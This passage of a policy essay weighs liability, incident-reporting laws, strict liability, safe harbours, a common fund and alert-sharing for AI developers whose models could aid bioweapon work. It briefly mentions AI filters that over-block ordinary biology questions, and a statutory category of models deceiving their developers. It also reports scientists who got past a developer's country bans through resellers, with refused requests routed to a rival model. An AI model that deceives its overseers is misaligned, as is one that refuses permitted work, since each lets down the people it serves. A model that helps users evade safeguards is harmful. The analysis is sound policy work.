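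Foreign victims would have even less recourse, because the Act excludes claims that arise in another country. If the outbreak spread from Boston to Nairobi, the families in Nairobi couldn't sue under it.

The developer might try to share the government's protection through the government-contractor defence. The Supreme Court set out the terms of this defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about the design of a military helicopter's escape hatch. The defence applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned officials about any dangers that it knew of and they didn't.

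The defence would probably fail here, because an agency that raises no objection hasn't specified anything, and the company was serving the virologist rather than the government. It would be stronger if a federal laboratory had bought the access and dictated how to vet its staff, but courts haven't tested the defence on an AI access decision.

### What the new AI laws require

Several newer laws make large AI developers manage and report risks before anyone sues. None of them says which biologists may use a model.

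| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main duties | Does it reach the decision to approve the virologist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Indirectly, because vetting can be one way to reduce risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Only if the company's framework covers vetting |
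| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster reporting | Only if the company's framework covers vetting |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Audits of developers | Only if the auditors examine access decisions |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No, though a company could choose to include it |

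The European law comes closest. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The law's accompanying code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard. Regulators could therefore ask a company why its vetting was so weak, even if they never looked at the virologist's application. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.2 billion.

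California's fines are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation. Its reporting duty also starts late. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. The California Legislature's analysis puts the shorter deadline at 24 hours. One kind of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths toward the 50, but the 2001 anthrax letters, with 22 victims, would still fall below that threshold.

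State officials may pass these reports to the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, also requires officials to consider trade secrets and national security before passing on a report. These rules protect sensitive details, but another AI company might never learn that the virologist had used a rival's model.

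New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that members of the public will also be able to report incidents, but that only the state can enforce the law, so victims can't sue under it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may accept federal rules in place of the state's reporting duty, according to Davis Polk.

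Smaller developers escape many of these duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how legislators switched from defining a large developer by computing power to defining it by revenue, and Fisher Phillips gives the threshold as $500 million. A university group that released a risky biological AI tool would be far below it. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the genome model Evo 2 used a few per cent of that.

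The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reporting incidents or stopping a model's deployment. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposes one, under which developers would continuously disclose risks and incidents and answer to the government. The White House accord doesn't fill the gap, because companies can break it without legal penalty.

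### Anthropic's September disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, or tried to, for work that could support biological weapons. Two cases involved experiments that might make a virus more dangerous, one involved a grant application about how viruses evade the immune system, and two involved toxins. All the work could also serve medicine, and Anthropic said it wasn't claiming that the scientists intended harm.

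The scientists hadn't gone through a vetting programme. They got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries, in some cases through resellers. The biology filters blocked the requests in the first case and limited the second scientist to the weakest models. The other three worked largely unimpeded, partly because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons. In the third case, Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour.

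Anthropic concluded that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer hazardous biological AI capabilities. The cases show that filters alone are not enough, but they can't establish how often vetting would stop a scientist with a real job at a state institute.

Anthropic gave details about whom it told for only one case. After investigating the first case in May, it shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities it didn't name. For the report as a whole, it said only that it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Telling other companies mattered because the reselling platform in the first case sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. The platform's operator was also using Claude again within days of the ban.

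Outside experts disagreed about what Anthropic had found. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was less certain, telling Volz that the company didn't know whether the research was meant for weapons.

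Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could tell from Anthropic's report whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. The pathogens already threaten public health, and armies, including America's, study diseases to protect their troops. Hiding from Anthropic might suggest a secret programme, but it might also mean that the scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. Koblentz's sceptical reading is the safer one, because the report gives no evidence about the institutions' wider work.

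Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. The National (2026) quotes an anonymous complaint on X that nobody could verify the claims. That criticism is fair for the biology cases, because Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. But naming scientists who may be innocent would be worse. An independent reviewer could examine the chat records in confidence and publish a verdict.

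Anthropic also believed that no company had publicly shared such evidence before. But two days earlier, Google had reported that someone had asked its Gemini model for a guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). That user stated his aim openly, so the case is much easier to judge than any of Anthropic's.

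No AI incident law seems to have required Anthropic to report the five cases. California's statute requires a report when a model deceives its own developer, but not when a customer, such as a reseller, does. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists this type of incident as "deliberate evasion of safeguards", a phrase that also seems to describe what the resellers did. The European duty covers incidents that lead to serious harm, and Anthropic reported no such harm. New York's law wasn't yet in force.

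Gounder writes that no US law required Anthropic to build the filter or publish the report. She is right about the report but slightly overstates the point about the filter, because California can penalise a large developer that drops a safeguard it promised in its published framework. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised Anthropic's efforts but regretted that they were voluntary.

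A duty to report near misses would need a high threshold. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it found that many new ones every month and had to report them all, officials would receive about 420 reports a year from one company.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its model helped cause, even if the developer had been careful. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for this rule, and for extra damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk too large to insure. Victims would no longer have to prove that the company's vetting was careless, and the company would have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had thought of.

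A company that had to pay for the whole cost of an outbreak would also have a strong reason to refuse people access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an access programme earns a company $10 million a year and produces medical benefits worth $150 million a year to everyone else. It also carries a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an outbreak costing $1 trillion, which averages out at $100 million a year. The public is better off with the programme, but the company would close it because its average liability would be ten times its earnings.

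But no company could pay $1 trillion. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion faces an average cost of only $5 million a year, so it would keep the programme open even if the medical benefits were close to zero. Strict liability can therefore make a company too cautious about harms it can pay for and not cautious enough about the worst ones.

Strict liability would push companies towards filters that block too much, because patients can't sue over a treatment that nobody developed. In June, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, complained that safeguards like those on Fable 5 at its launch would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

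Europe's revised product-liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a maker can't avoid liability on the grounds that someone else's act also contributed to the harm. Victims must still prove that the product was defective, and courts haven't yet decided whether a model is defective because a vetted user abused it.

### A safe harbour for approved vetting

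A safe harbour would protect developers from liability if they followed an approved access standard. SecureBio has proposed one for companies that submit their models to independent tests, and legislators could extend it to companies that vet their users. Companies would know what they had to do, and a small developer could serve biologists without risking bankruptcy because one impostor got through.

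The danger is that companies will do only the checks the standard lists. Suppose it requires a passport check, an employer's letter and a project description, and the virologist supplies all three. A reviewer notices that his plan makes no scientific sense, but the standard doesn't require her to judge it. The company has reason not to inquire further, because that would cost money and might turn up a warning it would rather not have on file.

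Legislators could withdraw the protection from any company that ignored a warning or failed tests that used fake applicants. They could also require companies to answer honest applicants by a deadline and hear appeals, because a company could otherwise keep its protection by refusing nearly everyone.

A safe harbour also leaves victims to bear the losses when a standard is inadequate. If the company met the standard and the virologist still got past its safeguards, his victims would have no claim against the company, so another fund would have to compensate them.

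### A cap and a common fund

The third proposal caps each developer's liability and requires all developers to contribute to a common fund, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear operators. Its main advantage is that the fund could pay victims even if investigators never learned which company's model the virologist had used. Each company would also have a financial reason to complain about a careless competitor.

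Above the cap, though, companies would have no further financial reason to prevent harm. Equal contributions would also make careful companies subsidise careless ones. The fund could charge more to companies that approved too many false applicants in tests, but it would have to guess the price because there is no history of biological claims. If it set prices by the number of biologists each company served, companies would again have a reason to turn people away.

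The United States already has a liability cap that might cover some biological AI safeguards. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology owe no more after an act of terrorism than the amount of insurance they are required to carry. MGM Resorts invoked the law after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting because its security contractor had this approval, but the case settled before a court ruled on the claim.

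The fund helps victims most, while the other two proposals mainly change how developers behave. A law could combine them by having the fund pay victims first and then recover money from any developer that had ignored warnings or failed its tests. This would let careful companies approve more honest scientists without risking ruin, while still giving developers a financial reason to be careful.

### Legal protection for companies that share alerts

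If the AI company had warned its competitors about the virologist, it might have faced a different kind of lawsuit, in which he claimed that the warning was false and had damaged his career. Communications law might also have limited what the company could share, although courts haven't settled how the relevant US statute applies to chatbots. If it does apply, a company could generally give account details to another company, but could volunteer them to the police only in cases such as a life-threatening emergency.

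Banks have statutory protection when they share suspicions about terrorist financing, but AI companies have nothing similar for biology. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats and exempts those exchanges from competition law. It might cover an alert about a stolen password, but it wouldn't cover a concern about someone's virology work. The law also isn't a dependable template, because Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025 before reviving it temporarily.

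Competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, but it usually allows rivals to share facts to prevent abuse. In 1925 the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers who were abusing their contracts to get extra cement, because each maker still decided for itself what to do. An agreement among AI companies never to serve a named scientist would be much riskier, since courts can treat it as a boycott. The risk would be greater still if the scientist worked for a small drug company that competed with one of the AI companies.

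Companies can lower this risk by reporting only what happened and letting each recipient decide whether to act. An independent body could handle the alerts so that competitors don't see one another's customer lists. Companies could also ask the US Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge the arrangement. In Europe, companies would need a lawful basis under data-protection rules to share suspicions about a named person.

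A new law could protect alerts that a trained reviewer makes in good faith about a specific biological danger. The protection should not cover warnings that a company knows are false or agreements about prices or customers. Scientists would also need a way to correct the record, because a company that can't be sued over a mistaken alert has less reason to check it before sending it.
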